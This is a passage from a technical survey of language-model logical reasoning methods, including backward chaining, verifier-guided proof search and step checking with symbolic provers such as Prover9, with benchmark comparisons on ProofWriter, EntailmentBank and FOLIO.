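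*METGEN* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system, built for EntailmentBank, that mixes forward and backward steps in a single search. A forward step combines two statements into a conclusion. A backward step takes the goal and one statement, and generates a second statement that, combined with the first, would yield the goal. From the goal "Anne is quiet" and R3, it could generate "Anne is nice and young", which becomes the new goal. Forward steps can then reach this new goal from F1, R1 and F2.

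LAMBADA takes its subgoals from the conditions of a rule, but MetGen's language model has to guess what is missing because the sentences in EntailmentBank often aren't written as rules. A separate model, the controller, scores every possible forward and backward step. The program carries out the top 10%, and the controller scores the results and keeps the ten most promising proof states.

With distractors in the input, MetGen reproduced 28.0% of the annotators' trees, compared with 25.6% for the 11-billion-parameter EntailmentWriter. MetGen's steps always have two premises, which lowers its score because it cannot match the 26% of test trees that contain larger steps. Backward steps contributed little to the improvement, since removing them lowered the score only to 27.0%, a difference of about three trees out of 340. Replacing the trained controller with a simple measure of text similarity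 lowered the score to 3.2%.

### Recent backward systems

*From Hypothesis to Premises* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines backward reasoning with partial translation into logic. Its system, HBLR, translates only the sentences whose meaning it can identify with high confidence and leaves the rest in English. A language model then assumes the goal is true and works back toward the premises. Another step checks the reasoning and rewrites it if it finds a mistake.

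HBLR's published algorithm keeps one current hypothesis and replaces it at each step. It returns "true" if the new statement agrees with the premises and "false" if the statement contradicts them. These two tests can't both be valid in general. Suppose F1 were "Anne is not kind", and the algorithm used R1 to replace "Anne is nice" with "Anne is kind". It would find a contradiction and return "false", although Anne is still nice because of R2 and F2. LAMBADA would go on to try R2. HBLR therefore relies on the language model and the checking step to avoid errors that a complete backward search would rule out.

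It nevertheless did well in tests. With GPT-4, Li and colleagues compared it with a variant that reasoned forward but used the same checking step:

| Test set | Forward variant | HBLR |
|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 95.41% | 99.36% |
| ProofWriter | 81.24% | 89.41% |
| FOLIO | 77.58% | 84.22% |

This is a more direct test of direction than comparing LAMBADA with Selection-Inference, because more of the system stays the same. However, it measures only answers, and in the earlier experiment with PaLM, backward chain of thought gave similar answers but worse proofs. HBLR's lead over ordinary chain of thought on ProofWriter also shrank from 21 points with GPT-4 to 6 points with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger, reasoning-trained model from 2025.

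Other recent work trains models to use both directions without a separate search program. *Construting Reverse Thinking* (2026) describes a model that chooses between forward and backward reasoning according to the type of problem. On several mathematics tests, its answers were shorter and more accurate than those of models that only reasoned forward. *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair* (2026) trains a model to repair a gap in its reasoning by writing the steps between a given earlier point and a later one.

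## Searching with a verifier and deciding when to stop

A model given the goal tends to write invalid steps toward it, as EntailmentWriter did. Without the goal, a model derives useless conclusions, as the iterative ProofWriter did. Useless conclusions matter little on ProofWriter's small theories, where a program can derive everything that follows. EntailmentBank's sentences are ordinary English and allow far more possible conclusions at each step. Yang and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why stepwise methods had done well on RuleTaker but not on EntailmentBank.

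Two systems from 2022 took opposite approaches to the problem. NLProofS, by Yang and colleagues, gives the goal to the model that writes the steps and uses a separate verifier to catch invalid ones. Creswell and Shanahan's system hides the question from the model that draws conclusions, then uses a scoring model to pick out the useful steps. Both systems search through many possible steps instead of accepting the first one.

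### NLProofS: a prover and a verifier

The prover in NLProofS is a T5 model that reads the goal, the given statements and the proof so far, and writes the next step. Yang and colleagues trained it on steps from reference proofs. For each step, the proof so far included every step below it in the tree and none above it. They included steps from other branches at random, so the prover learned to continue from many different partial proofs.

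The prover writes several candidates for each step. A program then discards any that have the wrong syntax or cite a conclusion not yet in the proof.

The verifier, which scores one step at a time, is a smaller language model, RoBERTa. Its training needs both valid and invalid steps, but reference proofs contain only valid ones. Yang and colleagues therefore made invalid steps automatically by altering the valid ones. The step from "Anne is nice", F2 and R3 to "Anne is quiet" could give these negative examples:

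| Change | Premises | Conclusion | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a premise | F2, R3 | Anne is quiet | both |
| Replace a premise with a similar distractor | "Anne is nice", F1, R3 | Anne is quiet | both |
| Copy a premise as the conclusion | "Anne is nice", F2, R3 | Anne is nice | EntailmentBank |
| Negate the conclusion | "Anne is nice", F2, R3 | Anne is not quiet | RuleTaker |

This method needs no extra annotation, but the labels are not always strictly right. A copied premise does follow from the premises, although it adds nothing to the proof. In everyday English, a conclusion may still follow after an obvious premise is removed.

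### The proof graph

NLProofS stores everything it has derived in a graph. Each conclusion has one step leading to it, which is the best one found so far. The scores work like this:

```
score(given statement) = 1
score(step)            = average of the verifier's and the prover's scores
score(conclusion)      = the smallest of score(step) and the scores of its premises
```

The prover's score is the likelihood it assigned to the step when it wrote it. A goal without a proof scores 0. The search then runs as follows:

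1. The prover writes a proof without any search, and the program puts it into the graph.
2. The program randomly picks a partial proof that it has not tried before.
3. The prover writes several possible next steps for it, and the program scores them.
4. If a step leads to a new conclusion, the program adds it. If the conclusion is already in the graph, the new step replaces the old one only if it gives a higher score. The program then updates every conclusion that depends on the change.
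5. If nothing has changed in this round, the program stops and returns the best proof of the goal. Otherwise, it goes back to step 2.

Suppose the first proof of "Anne is quiet" is the bad trace from F1 and R3, and its step scores 0.20. The search could repair it like this:

| Round | New step | Step score | Effect on the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F1, R1 → Anne is nice | 0.90 | "Anne is nice" enters with 0.90 |
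| 2 | "Anne is nice", F2, R3 → Anne is quiet | 0.95 | "Anne is quiet" rises from 0.20 to 0.90 |
| 3 | F2, R2 → Anne is nice | 0.97 | "Anne is nice" rises to 0.97 and "Anne is quiet" to 0.95 |

In the third round, a better proof of "Anne is nice" also improves the proof of the goal, though the step that concludes the goal stays the same.

The graph can never contain a circular proof, because a conclusion never scores higher than its premises. If "Anne is quiet" was derived from "Anne is nice", a step back to "Anne is nice" could not score higher than "Anne is nice" already does.

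The stopping rule is less reliable because the search ends after a single round without improvement, even if the program happened to pick a poor partial proof and another could have led to something better.

### Minimum or product

NLProofS scores a proof by its weakest step, as the neural theorem prover did. *Deductive Beam Search* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the step scores instead. For a proof with five steps that each score 0.9, the minimum is 0.90 and the product is 0.59. A one-step proof that scores 0.8 would therefore rank below the five-step proof under the first method and above it under the second.

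Multiplying the scores makes sense if they are probabilities and the errors are independent, because every extra step adds another chance of error. Taking the minimum ignores length. This matters more for NLProofS, which compares proofs of different lengths, than for Zhu and colleagues' method, which extends all candidates one step at a time and so mostly compares proofs of equal length.

In practice, the minimum did not make NLProofS's proofs too long. On EntailmentBank's validation problems with distractors, the proofs averaged 2.9 steps, compared with 2.7 without search and 3.2 in the annotators' trees.

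### What the search added on EntailmentBank

With distractors in the input, NLProofS reproduced 33.3% of the annotators' trees, compared with 20.9% for EntailmentWriter with a model of the same size and 27.7% for the smaller version of MetGen. NLProofS also chose exactly the right given sentences for 58.8% of the trees, compared with 46.1% for MetGen and 35.6% for EntailmentWriter. In the hardest setting, where the input comes from a search through 12,000 sentences, MetGen reproduced slightly more trees than NLProofS (8.6% against 6.9%). MetGen had additional training data from Wikipedia.

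Yang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what each one contributed:

| Version | Trees fully correct |
|---|---|
| Full system | 33.3% |
| Search with the prover's score only | 31.9% |
| One step at a time, no search | 31.8% |
| Search with the verifier's score only | 29.7% |
| Whole proof in one pass | 27.1% |

Most of the lead over EntailmentWriter came from the better implementation and the step-by-step method. The search added only 1.5 points, or about five trees out of 340, and results varied by about that much between training runs.

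Searching with the verifier's score alone gave worse results than not searching, probably because the verifier only judges whether a step is valid, while the test compares the proof with the one an annotator wrote. The prover's likelihood is a better guide to the annotator's proof.

Exact matching also understates the benefit. Yang and colleagues read 100 steps from each of three systems and judged 43% of EntailmentWriter's steps valid, compared with 65% for NLProofS without search and 77% with it. So the verifier and search removed many invalid steps. However, if 77% of steps are valid and errors are independent, only 46% of three-step proofs have no invalid steps.

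To find the weakest part of the system, Yang and colleagues gave each model access to the reference proofs in turn. Adding the correct next steps to the prover's candidates raised the share of correct trees on the validation problems by 29.2 percentage points, to 66.3%. Making the verifier give every reference step the highest score added only 0.8 points by itself, but 8.9 points when the prover's candidates already included the correct steps.

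The prover was therefore the main bottleneck, since even a perfect verifier can't select a step that the prover never generated. Yang and colleagues point out that the candidates lacked variety, and some differed only in the order of their premises. The test probably exaggerates the prover's weakness, though, because the added steps came from the same trees that the system had to reproduce.

### Why RuleTaker needed the verifier

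The verifier mattered far more on RuleTaker, where a goal can be true, false or unknown. NLProofS tries to prove both the goal and its negation, and a simple classifier turns the two proof scores into an answer. If "Bob is big" scores high and its negation scores low, the answer is "true". If both score low, as they should for "Bob is quiet", the answer is "unknown".

Searching with the verifier's score gave the right answer on 99.3% of open-world problems up to depth 3. Without the score, accuracy fell to 67.0%. The prover was trained only on provable goals, so it also wrote confident proofs for unprovable ones. EntailmentBank does not expose this weakness because all its goals are provable.

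The share of correct proofs fell much less, from 99.2% to 91.4%. The prover probably cited the same premises for a goal and its negation. For example, it could cite F3 and R4 for both "Bob is big" and "Bob is not big". The answer depends on the difference between the two, but the proof score doesn't measure it. Even on depth-0 questions, which only need a lookup, 98.9% of the proofs were correct but only 55.6% of the answers were.

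The iterative ProofWriter did slightly better on the same problems, answering 99.8% correctly. On theories this small, deriving everything worked at least as well as a guided search.

### Faithful Reasoning: a value function for useful steps

Creswell and Shanahan kept the two modules of Selection-Inference. Since the inference module cannot direct its steps toward the goal, the main danger is a valid step that does not help reach it.

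They therefore trained a value function, a language model that reads the context, the question and the trace so far and estimates the probability that the latest step is "correct". A correct step must be valid and lie on the shortest reference proof. For the goal "Anne is quiet", the step from F3 and R4 to "Bob is big" should get a high score from NLProofS's verifier but a low one from the value function.

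The negative examples again came from altered proofs. Creswell and Shanahan replaced one premise of a correct step with a random statement from the context and had the inference module generate a new conclusion. The value function therefore trained on the kind of conclusion the module generates after a bad choice of premise.

The value function guides a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of traces at a time. Suppose the search keeps two traces and tries three next steps for each. Its three possible first steps might be "Anne is nice", "Bob is big" and the invalid "Anne is quiet", and it keeps the two with the highest values. It then extends each in three ways, keeps the best two of the six results, and repeats this until both traces have stopped. Unlike NLProofS, the search does not combine steps from different traces, so when it drops a trace, it also loses any useful conclusion in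 that trace.

All the models had 7 billion parameters. The baseline in this comparison was a single model that read the question and wrote both the premises and the conclusions. Both systems used the same method to decide when to stop. These are the answer accuracies on ProofWriter:

| System | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no search | 97.0% | 93.1% | 84.8% | 44.6% | 79.9% |
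| One model, with search | 98.7% | 96.0% | 90.3% | 56.8% | 85.4% |
| Selection and inference, no search | 98.3% | 94.1% | 82.4% | 38.4% | 78.3% |
| Selection and inference, with search | 99.4% | 98.1% | 92.0% | 63.4% | 88.1% |

Without search, separating the two modules lowered accuracy at depth 5 from 44.6% to 38.4%. Search raised the separated modules' accuracy by 25 points and the single model's by 12. Separation therefore improved accuracy on deep problems only when combined with search.

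Half the goals are true and half are false, so guessing would score about 50%. Some accuracies are lower than that because the system could also answer "unknown". Creswell and Shanahan had left out the problems with that answer, so it always counted as wrong. When the system answered "true" or "false", it was almost always right, so most of its failures were proofs that it didn't finish.

The value function also worked on problems unlike those it was trained on. A version trained on EntailmentBank's science questions reached 61.7% at depth 5 on ProofWriter, close to the 63.4% reached by the version trained on ProofWriter.

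Creswell and Shanahan also turned EntailmentBank into a multiple-choice test:

| System | Without distractors | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no search | 78.5% | 60.3% |
| One model, with search | 82.9% | 76.2% |
| Selection and inference, no search | 72.4% | 55.9% |
| Selection and inference, with search | 83.2% | 72.9% |

On questions with distractors, the single model's answers remained slightly more accurate than the separated system's even after both used search, but the single model often relied on invented facts. The separated system's advantage here was the quality of its proofs.

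A high value did not always mean an efficient proof. One of the highest-scoring ProofWriter traces contained the inference "the rabbit needs the rabbit" three times in a row. Creswell and Shanahan attribute this to repeated steps in the reference proofs. The repeated steps are valid, but each uses one of a limited number of steps.

### Stopping rules

A proof search needs a rule for when to stop and what to answer if it has found no proof. The systems so far use quite different rules:

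| System | When it stops | When it answers "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-Inference | after a fixed number of steps | never, in the original ProofWriter test |
| Faithful Reasoning | when a trained model accepts the latest conclusion, or at a step limit | at the step limit |
| LAMBADA | when it settles the goal, or has tried every matching rule within a depth limit | when no rule works within the limit |
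| LogicTree | when it settles the goal, has nothing left to try, or reaches a step limit | in the last two cases |
| NLProofS on RuleTaker | when a round of search changes nothing | when the goal and its negation both score low |

If a reasoner runs for a fixed number of steps, too few can leave the proof unfinished, and extra steps can add false conclusions. Failed and repeated steps also count toward the total. Selection-Inference left many proofs incomplete, which He and Roy attribute to such steps. Its proof accuracy on ProofWriter was 68.0%, compared with 73.5% for ordinary chain of thought.

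Creswell and Shanahan's *halter* is a language model that decides after every step whether to stop. On the multiple-choice questions, it first determines from the question and the latest conclusion whether it can answer. If it can, it picks the answer choice closest to that conclusion, without seeing the question.

In the runway example, the question is how to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The first conclusion, that airport runways are paths for planes, doesn't answer it, so the search continues. The next conclusion is that more runways usually mean less congestion, so the halter should now stop the search and choose "increasing the number of runways at the airport". Leaving the question out of the second stage makes it harder for the model to answer from general knowledge instead of from the proof.

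The halter's training examples came from reference proofs, with each intermediate conclusion labelled "no" and the last one labelled "yes". The halter answered practically all the ProofWriter questions correctly when given complete reference proofs, but only 88.8% of the EntailmentBank questions even with such proofs.

The system's "unknown" means the search found no answer within the step limit, which doesn't show that none exists. It is still useful when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. On EntailmentBank with distractors, 83.7% of the system's answers were right when Creswell and Shanahan excluded the questions it answered with "unknown". But their tests contained no problems for which "unknown" was the right answer, so they didn't measure how well the halter would handle such problems.

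LAMBADA's depth limit has a similar weakness, since a proof may lie just beyond it. LogicTree limits the total number of steps instead, so it can follow one long line of reasoning as far as the limit allows. It compares each new conclusion with the goal and abandons a branch that only repeats a stored fact. LogicTree answers "unknown" both when it runs out of branches and when it runs out of steps, so a user cannot tell which happened. The answer is well supported only in the first case, provided that LogicTree did not overlook a rule.

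NLProofS bases its answer on evidence for and against the goal. This doesn't require a complete search, but it does require low scores for false goals, which the prover alone could not provide.

Language models without a search program also have difficulty recognising when no proof exists. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) tested three small open models on generated problems, half of which had a necessary link removed. On price puzzles, the correct answer to the problems with a missing link was "Unknown". Two of the models had consistently low accuracy on these, while the third, Qwen-3-1.7B, did moderately well on easy ones but much worse beyond six steps. A model that always answered "Unknown" would have scored perfectly on these problems, so accuracy on the answerable ones matters too. On those, all three models' accuracy fell almost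 to zero beyond six steps. The largest model had only 3 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about larger ones.

Liu and colleagues made example solutions for training that explore every other branch before following the one that leads to the answer. A model that learned to search this way would have explored every branch before answering "Unknown".

### ARES: keeping one error from hiding another

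A verifier can also be misled by an earlier mistake. Suppose a trace about Bob contains these conclusions:

1. Bob is young.
2. Bob is nice. (from 1 and R2)
3. Bob is quiet. (from 1, 2 and R3)

Nothing in the theory supports the first conclusion. The other two follow from it, so a verifier that accepts all earlier conclusions as premises would find only one error and approve the final answer.

You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, address this with a method called ARES. It uses a language model to estimate the probability that a conclusion follows from a set of premises. ARES goes through the trace many times and randomly keeps or drops each conclusion according to that probability. Later conclusions can use only what it has kept. A conclusion's score is its average probability over all the runs.

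If the model gives "Bob is young" a probability of 0.05, ARES keeps it in about one run out of twenty. "Bob is nice" and "Bob is quiet" follow only in those runs, so they also score about 0.05.

NLProofS's minimum would give the same result here, because a weak premise limits the score of everything that depends on it. The two methods differ when several premises are uncertain. If a conclusion needs two premises that ARES keeps independently with probability 0.8 each, ARES scores it at most 0.64, while the minimum could still be 0.8. ARES also doesn't need a list of the premises each step cites, since the model is given all the statements that remain.

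You and colleagues prove how many runs are enough for a given precision:

```
N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)
```

Here m is the number of conclusions in the trace. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated score is within ε of the exact average. For ten conclusions and ε = δ = 0.1, this takes 265 runs. The guarantee covers only sampling error. If the language model wrongly treats kind people as always quiet, more runs will make the estimates more precise but won't correct that mistake.

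They tested ARES on four collections of reasoning traces. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines how many errors a method finds with how many of its alarms are correct, and gives sound and unsound steps equal weight. "Best other" is the highest score among seven other methods:

| Test set | ARES, GPT-4o-mini | Best other | ARES, Qwen3-4B | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | 0.640 | 0.643 | 0.636 | 0.675 |
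| DeltaBench | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.498 | 0.579 |
| ClaimTrees | 0.903 | 0.628 | 0.723 | 0.521 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 0.633 | 0.589 | 0.517 | 0.601 |

On ClaimTrees, which You et al. built specifically to contain errors that carry forward, ARES scored at least 0.89 on chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. On PRMBench and DeltaBench, where such errors are less common and often unlabelled, ARES roughly matched the best alternative when using GPT-4o-mini and trailed it when using the smaller Qwen3-4B.

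ARES checks finished traces and does not search for new ones, but it can help choose between them. One test measured how often it picked the correct one of two PRMBench solutions. It succeeded 66% of the time using only the last step's score, and no other method exceeded 31%. It succeeded 73% of the time using the average score of all steps, but a simpler method that treats all earlier steps as correct reached 79%.

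### Step search with newer models

A trained verifier does not necessarily improve a search on new kinds of problems. Zhu and colleagues first trained their verifier on arithmetic solutions they had altered by swapping numbers or moving a later step earlier. They then added mistakes the verifier had found in the output of Llama 2, a 2023 language model. With the smallest version of Llama 2, the search raised average accuracy on five arithmetic tests by 5.3 points but lowered accuracy on a coin-flipping puzzle by 2.2 points.

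Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Informativeness Search for Effective and Efficient LLM Reasoning*, tried the same method on ProofWriter. It did worse than ordinary chain of thought:

| Method | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 40.0% | 55.3% |
| Deductive beam search | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Search for informative steps | 50.3% | 61.3% |

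The last row is their own method, which has no trained verifier. It filters out steps whose conclusions are too similar to earlier ones and prefers steps that draw on earlier conclusions the model has rarely used. Repeated steps were also a problem in Selection-Inference and Faithful Reasoning. A verifier that only checks validity will accept repeated steps, so a search needs another way to reject them.

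Search methods also differ in what they do after a bad step. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, score each step with the help of a symbolic solver. If the score is too low, the language model receives a short description of the error and rewrites that step. They compared this with beam search and with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations to estimate which steps are promising. On SARA, a set of tax-law problems, GPT-4o-mini did best with immediate rewriting:

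| Method | Right answers | Steps that failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 60.3% | 32.6% |
| Beam search | 69.1% | 23.8% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 72.1% | 26.8% |
| Immediate rewriting | 73.2% | 10.8% |

The ranking depended on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, beam search gave slightly more correct answers than rewriting (65.4% versus 63.6%), though rewriting still left fewer unverified steps.

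On ProofWriter, rewriting raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 54.3% to 79.9%, but four of the seven models Hu and colleagues tested got slightly worse. One of them, GPT-5-nano, scored 100% without the search and 99.5% with it.

Step search is still used where models make more mistakes. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes a beam search for mathematics problems that keeps four partial solutions and tries up to twelve continuations of each. With twelve continuations, its scoring model gave results 4.9% better on two tests than a scoring model trained only on whether final answers were right. In logic, a model can also learn from a proof checker during training instead of relying on one for each new problem. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) reports that on ProverQA, Qwen3-8B trained this way came close to the answer accuracy of systems that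 use several rounds of reasoning and checking.

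## Checking steps with a symbolic theorem prover

The verifiers in the last section are language models and can misjudge a step. A symbolic prover does not make this kind of mistake, but it needs a language model to translate the English into formulas, a task called autoformalization.

A system can translate the whole problem and leave all the reasoning to the prover. Alternatively, a language model can write the proof and the prover can check each step.

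### Translating the whole problem

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, translated whole problems. Their language model turns every statement and the goal into formulas, and a solver works out the answer. For the theory about Anne and Bob, the translation could look like this, where ∧ means "and":

```
F1    kind(anne)
F2    young(anne)
F3    rough(bob)
R1    ∀x (kind(x) → nice(x))
R2    ∀x (young(x) → nice(x))
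R3    ∀x ((nice(x) ∧ young(x)) → quiet(x))
R4    ∀x (rough(x) → big(x))
Goal  quiet(anne)
```

Logic-LM uses different solvers for different problems, including Prover9 for FOLIO and a program that chains rules forward and backward for ProofWriter and PrOntoQA. If the solver cannot run the formulas, the system falls back on chain of thought. These are its results with GPT-4 in 2023. AR-LSAT is a set of questions from the US law school admission test:

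| Test set | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Translations that ran | Accuracy when they ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% | 83.2% |
| ProofWriter | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| FOLIO | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| AR-LSAT | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% | 60.0% |

The language model only translates, so a deeper proof does not make its task harder. On ProofWriter, Logic-LM's lead over chain of thought grew from 7.1% at depth 0 to 39.4% at depth 5.

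The method's weakness shows on PrOntoQA, where every translation ran but about one answer in six was wrong, most likely because some formulas did not match their sentences. An optional stage sends the solver's error messages back to the language model so that it can correct the formulas. This helps with errors such as a missing bracket, but not with formulas that run and have the wrong meaning. On FOLIO, the stage raised the share of translations that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, but the accuracy of those that ran fell slightly, from 80.4% to 79.9%.

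*LINC* (2023) describes a similar system that translates each problem ten times, applies Prover9 to every version and takes a majority vote among those that run. Voting helps with occasional mistakes but not with those the model makes every time. *LINC*'s mistakes differed greatly from those of chain of thought, which suggested that combining the two could help.

### Common translation errors

Leaving the reasoning to a prover should make a system less sensitive to what a problem is about. Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025), in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, tested this on 81 problems based on FOLIO. In a second version of each problem, implausible nouns replaced the key nouns while the logic stayed the same. These are the accuracies of chain of thought and LINC with five open models:

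| Model | Chain of thought, original | Chain of thought, swapped | LINC, original | LINC, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 87.7% | 61.7% | 60.5% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 72.8% | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.6% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 88.9% | 90.1% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

LINC's accuracy changed by less than five points with every model, while chain of thought lost about 26 points with Mistral and about 20 with Llama. But even with the swapped nouns, chain of thought, which doesn't use the prover, was more accurate than LINC in all five cases.

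The problem was in the translations. On the full FOLIO validation set, Prover9 could not process 341 of 2,040 translations. In some, the same predicate had two arguments in one formula and one in another, as in `Likes(x, y)` and `Likes(x)`. Others had missing brackets or incomplete formulas. Translations that ran could still fail because the model used different names for related things. If one formula is about `Dog` and another about `CuteDog`, the prover cannot infer that cute dogs are dogs, so it returns "uncertain". When Bansal and colleagues had the models explain each sentence before translating it, accuracy on this set rose with all five models but stayed below that of chain of thought.

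The notation also matters. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters to translate syllogisms for Prover9. The model wrote its formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language that is common in training data, and a simple program converted them to Prover9's format. They tried several variants:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
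| Model writes LaTeX, Prover9 decides | 95.8% |
| Model writes Prover9's format, Prover9 decides | 86.0% |
| Model answers directly from the English | 84.2% |
| Model translates, then decides from the formulas itself | 79.2% |

When the model wrote Prover9's format directly, 18% of the formulas had syntax errors. The last row shows that this small model was much better at translating than at reasoning with the translations. In one of the few clear errors, the full system introduced a new predicate, `noncomputer(x)`, where the other formulas required "not `computer(x)`".

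### How far one error spreads

Suppose a model translates the theory about Anne and Bob correctly but leaves out a bracket in R3. If the system sends the whole problem to Prover9, the prover cannot parse the input and gives no answer, even for "Bob is big", which does not depend on R3.

If the system checks one step at a time, the prover receives two small problems:

- Do F1 and R1 imply "Anne is nice"?
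- Do "Anne is nice", F2 and R3 imply "Anne is quiet"?

The first step passes and the second fails. An error in R4 would also stop the whole-problem method, but it would not affect either step, because neither cites R4.

### Hybrid Reasoning

Canoğlu and Qara built their 2026 system, Hybrid Reasoning, around such small checks. It works as follows:

```
tree, answer = Model(theory, goal)
kept = steps in tree that Prover9 proves from their cited premises
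if answer is "true" or "false": return answer
if theory + kept proves the goal: return "true"
if theory + kept proves the goal's negation: return "false"
return "uncertain"
```

The language model first writes a proof tree and an answer. Each step lists the given statements and earlier conclusions it uses. For every step, the system translates these and the step's conclusion into logic and runs Prover9. It drops any step that fails, but does not count the failure as evidence against the model's answer.

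The last stage, called repair, runs only if the model answered "uncertain". Suppose the model derives "Anne is nice", stops there and answers "uncertain". Prover9 accepts the step, and the system adds "Anne is nice" to the seven given statements. The prover can derive "Anne is quiet" from these eight statements, so the system changes the answer to "true".

Canoğlu and Qara tested the system with DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 Flash. They used 182 problems from FOLIO, 225 from ProofWriter, 210 from the hardest level of ProverQA and 200 from PrOntoQA. The FOLIO set left out 22 problems with known faults. These are the average accuracies over the five models:

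| Method | FOLIO | ProofWriter | ProverQA | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 80.9% | 87.0% | 65.0% | 99.5% |
| Logic-LM | 83.1% | 81.6% | 73.9% | 97.8% |
| LINC | 78.0% | 96.4% | 64.8% | 100% |
| Whole-problem translation | 77.5% | 97.2% | 71.5% | 100% |
| Hybrid Reasoning before repair | 82.3% | 87.4% | 65.0% | 99.9% |
| Hybrid Reasoning | 88.4% | 96.8% | 78.8% | 100% |

"Whole-problem translation" is their own version of that method, with the same translator and prover as Hybrid Reasoning.

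Hybrid Reasoning was 5.3 points ahead of the best competing method on FOLIO and 4.9 points ahead on ProverQA. Both leads were statistically significant when averaged over the five models. For individual models, its lead over Logic-LM was significant only with GPT-5 Nano on FOLIO. On ProofWriter, whole-problem translation had a marginal lead that was not significant. ProofWriter's template sentences are easy to translate, so checking steps separately helps less there.

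### Proofs that stop too early

The steps were mostly sound, but the models usually failed by stopping before they reached the goal. On the three sets with an "uncertain" answer, they proposed an average of 4.4 steps per problem, and 93% of the steps passed. On ProverQA, they answered "uncertain" for 47.4% of the problems that had a definite answer and gave the opposite answer for only 1.4%. Their proofs averaged 4.9 steps for the "uncertain" cases and 8.7 for the problems they correctly answered "true" or "false".

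In one ProofWriter problem, the goal was "Bob is green". Grok 4.3 correctly derived that Bob is smart, then stopped because it found no connection between Bob and being green. Four more steps would have shown that Bob is furry, big, kind and therefore not green, and the repair stage found this answer.

Repair changed 378 of the "uncertain" answers. It corrected 326 wrong answers, made 19 right answers wrong, and replaced 33 wrong answers with other wrong answers.

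Most of this gain did not depend on the checked steps. Canoğlu and Qara also ran repair in two other ways, using the same proof trees and answers:

| Statements used for repair | FOLIO | ProofWriter | ProverQA | Average of all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 82.3% | 87.4% | 65.0% | 83.6% |
| Given statements only | 86.9% | 97.4% | 77.0% | 90.3% |
| Given statements and all proposed steps | 85.2% | 93.1% | 77.0% | 88.8% |
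| Given statements and steps that passed | 88.4% | 96.8% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Using only the given statements produced 6.7 of the 7.4 points gained. This version translates the whole problem, but only where the language model did not reach an answer. So the system works mainly because the model and the prover fail on different problems, as LINC's results had suggested. Adding checked steps gained 1.5 more points on FOLIO and 1.8 on ProverQA, while adding unchecked steps lowered the average, mostly because of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

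A failed check is also a sign that the model's answer may be wrong. On ProofWriter, the models' own answers were right 91.3% of the time when every step passed and 65.5% when only some did. On ProverQA, the difference was smaller, 65.3% versus 57.1%.

Letting the prover override "true" and "false" answers as well would not have helped. It would have changed 13 of 2,500 such answers, correcting three and making seven correct ones wrong.

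### What a passed check covers

When a step passes, the certificate guarantees only that the formula for its conclusion follows from the formulas for its cited premises. It does not guarantee the same for the sentences they were translated from, because the translator may have misread a sentence, as in the first section's example of the two readings of R3.

The certificate also does not establish the statements that a step cites. One FOLIO problem includes several rules about restaurants and a statement about Subway, but no statement that Subway is a restaurant. Two of DeepSeek V4 Flash's steps relied on this missing premise, and the prover rejected both. It then accepted two later steps that cited the rejected ones, because their conclusions followed from the statements they cited. On FOLIO, 12.8% of the accepted steps relied on a rejected one in this way. A complete proof therefore requires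 every step to pass, back to the given statements.

A failed check is less conclusive than a passed one. The prover rejected 2.8% of the steps that the models labelled as modus ponens, 21.5% of those that combined several inferences, and 28.7% of those that restated something in other words. Some of the rejected steps were wrong, but others left out a premise or relied on common knowledge.

Hybrid Reasoning does not certify the answers "true" and "false" when they come directly from the model. In one case, the premises placed Beijing in northern China and the goal placed it in southern China. The model's answer was "false", but the expected answer was "uncertain", because the premises did not rule out Beijing being in both. The prover rejected the step, yet the system kept the answer. Of the 83 wrong answers of this kind on the three sets, 58 had no validated link between the proof and the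 goal. A user who needs a proof could discard answers without this link, but the system would then answer fewer questions.

### Contradictory formulas prove anything

A single wrong formula can also make the prover accept every goal. Suppose the theory about Anne and Bob has two more statements:

- People who are either kind or young, but not both, are tall.
- Anne is not tall.

Anne is both kind and young, so the new rule does not apply to her and the theory is consistent. But if the translator omits "but not both", the formulas imply that Anne is tall, which contradicts the second statement.

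To test whether Bob is quiet, a prover of this type adds the negation of the goal, "Bob is not quiet", and searches for a contradiction. It finds the one about Anne and reports a proof. It would "prove" that Bob is not quiet in the same way. Neither proof has anything to do with Bob, but both are correct for the formulas the prover received.

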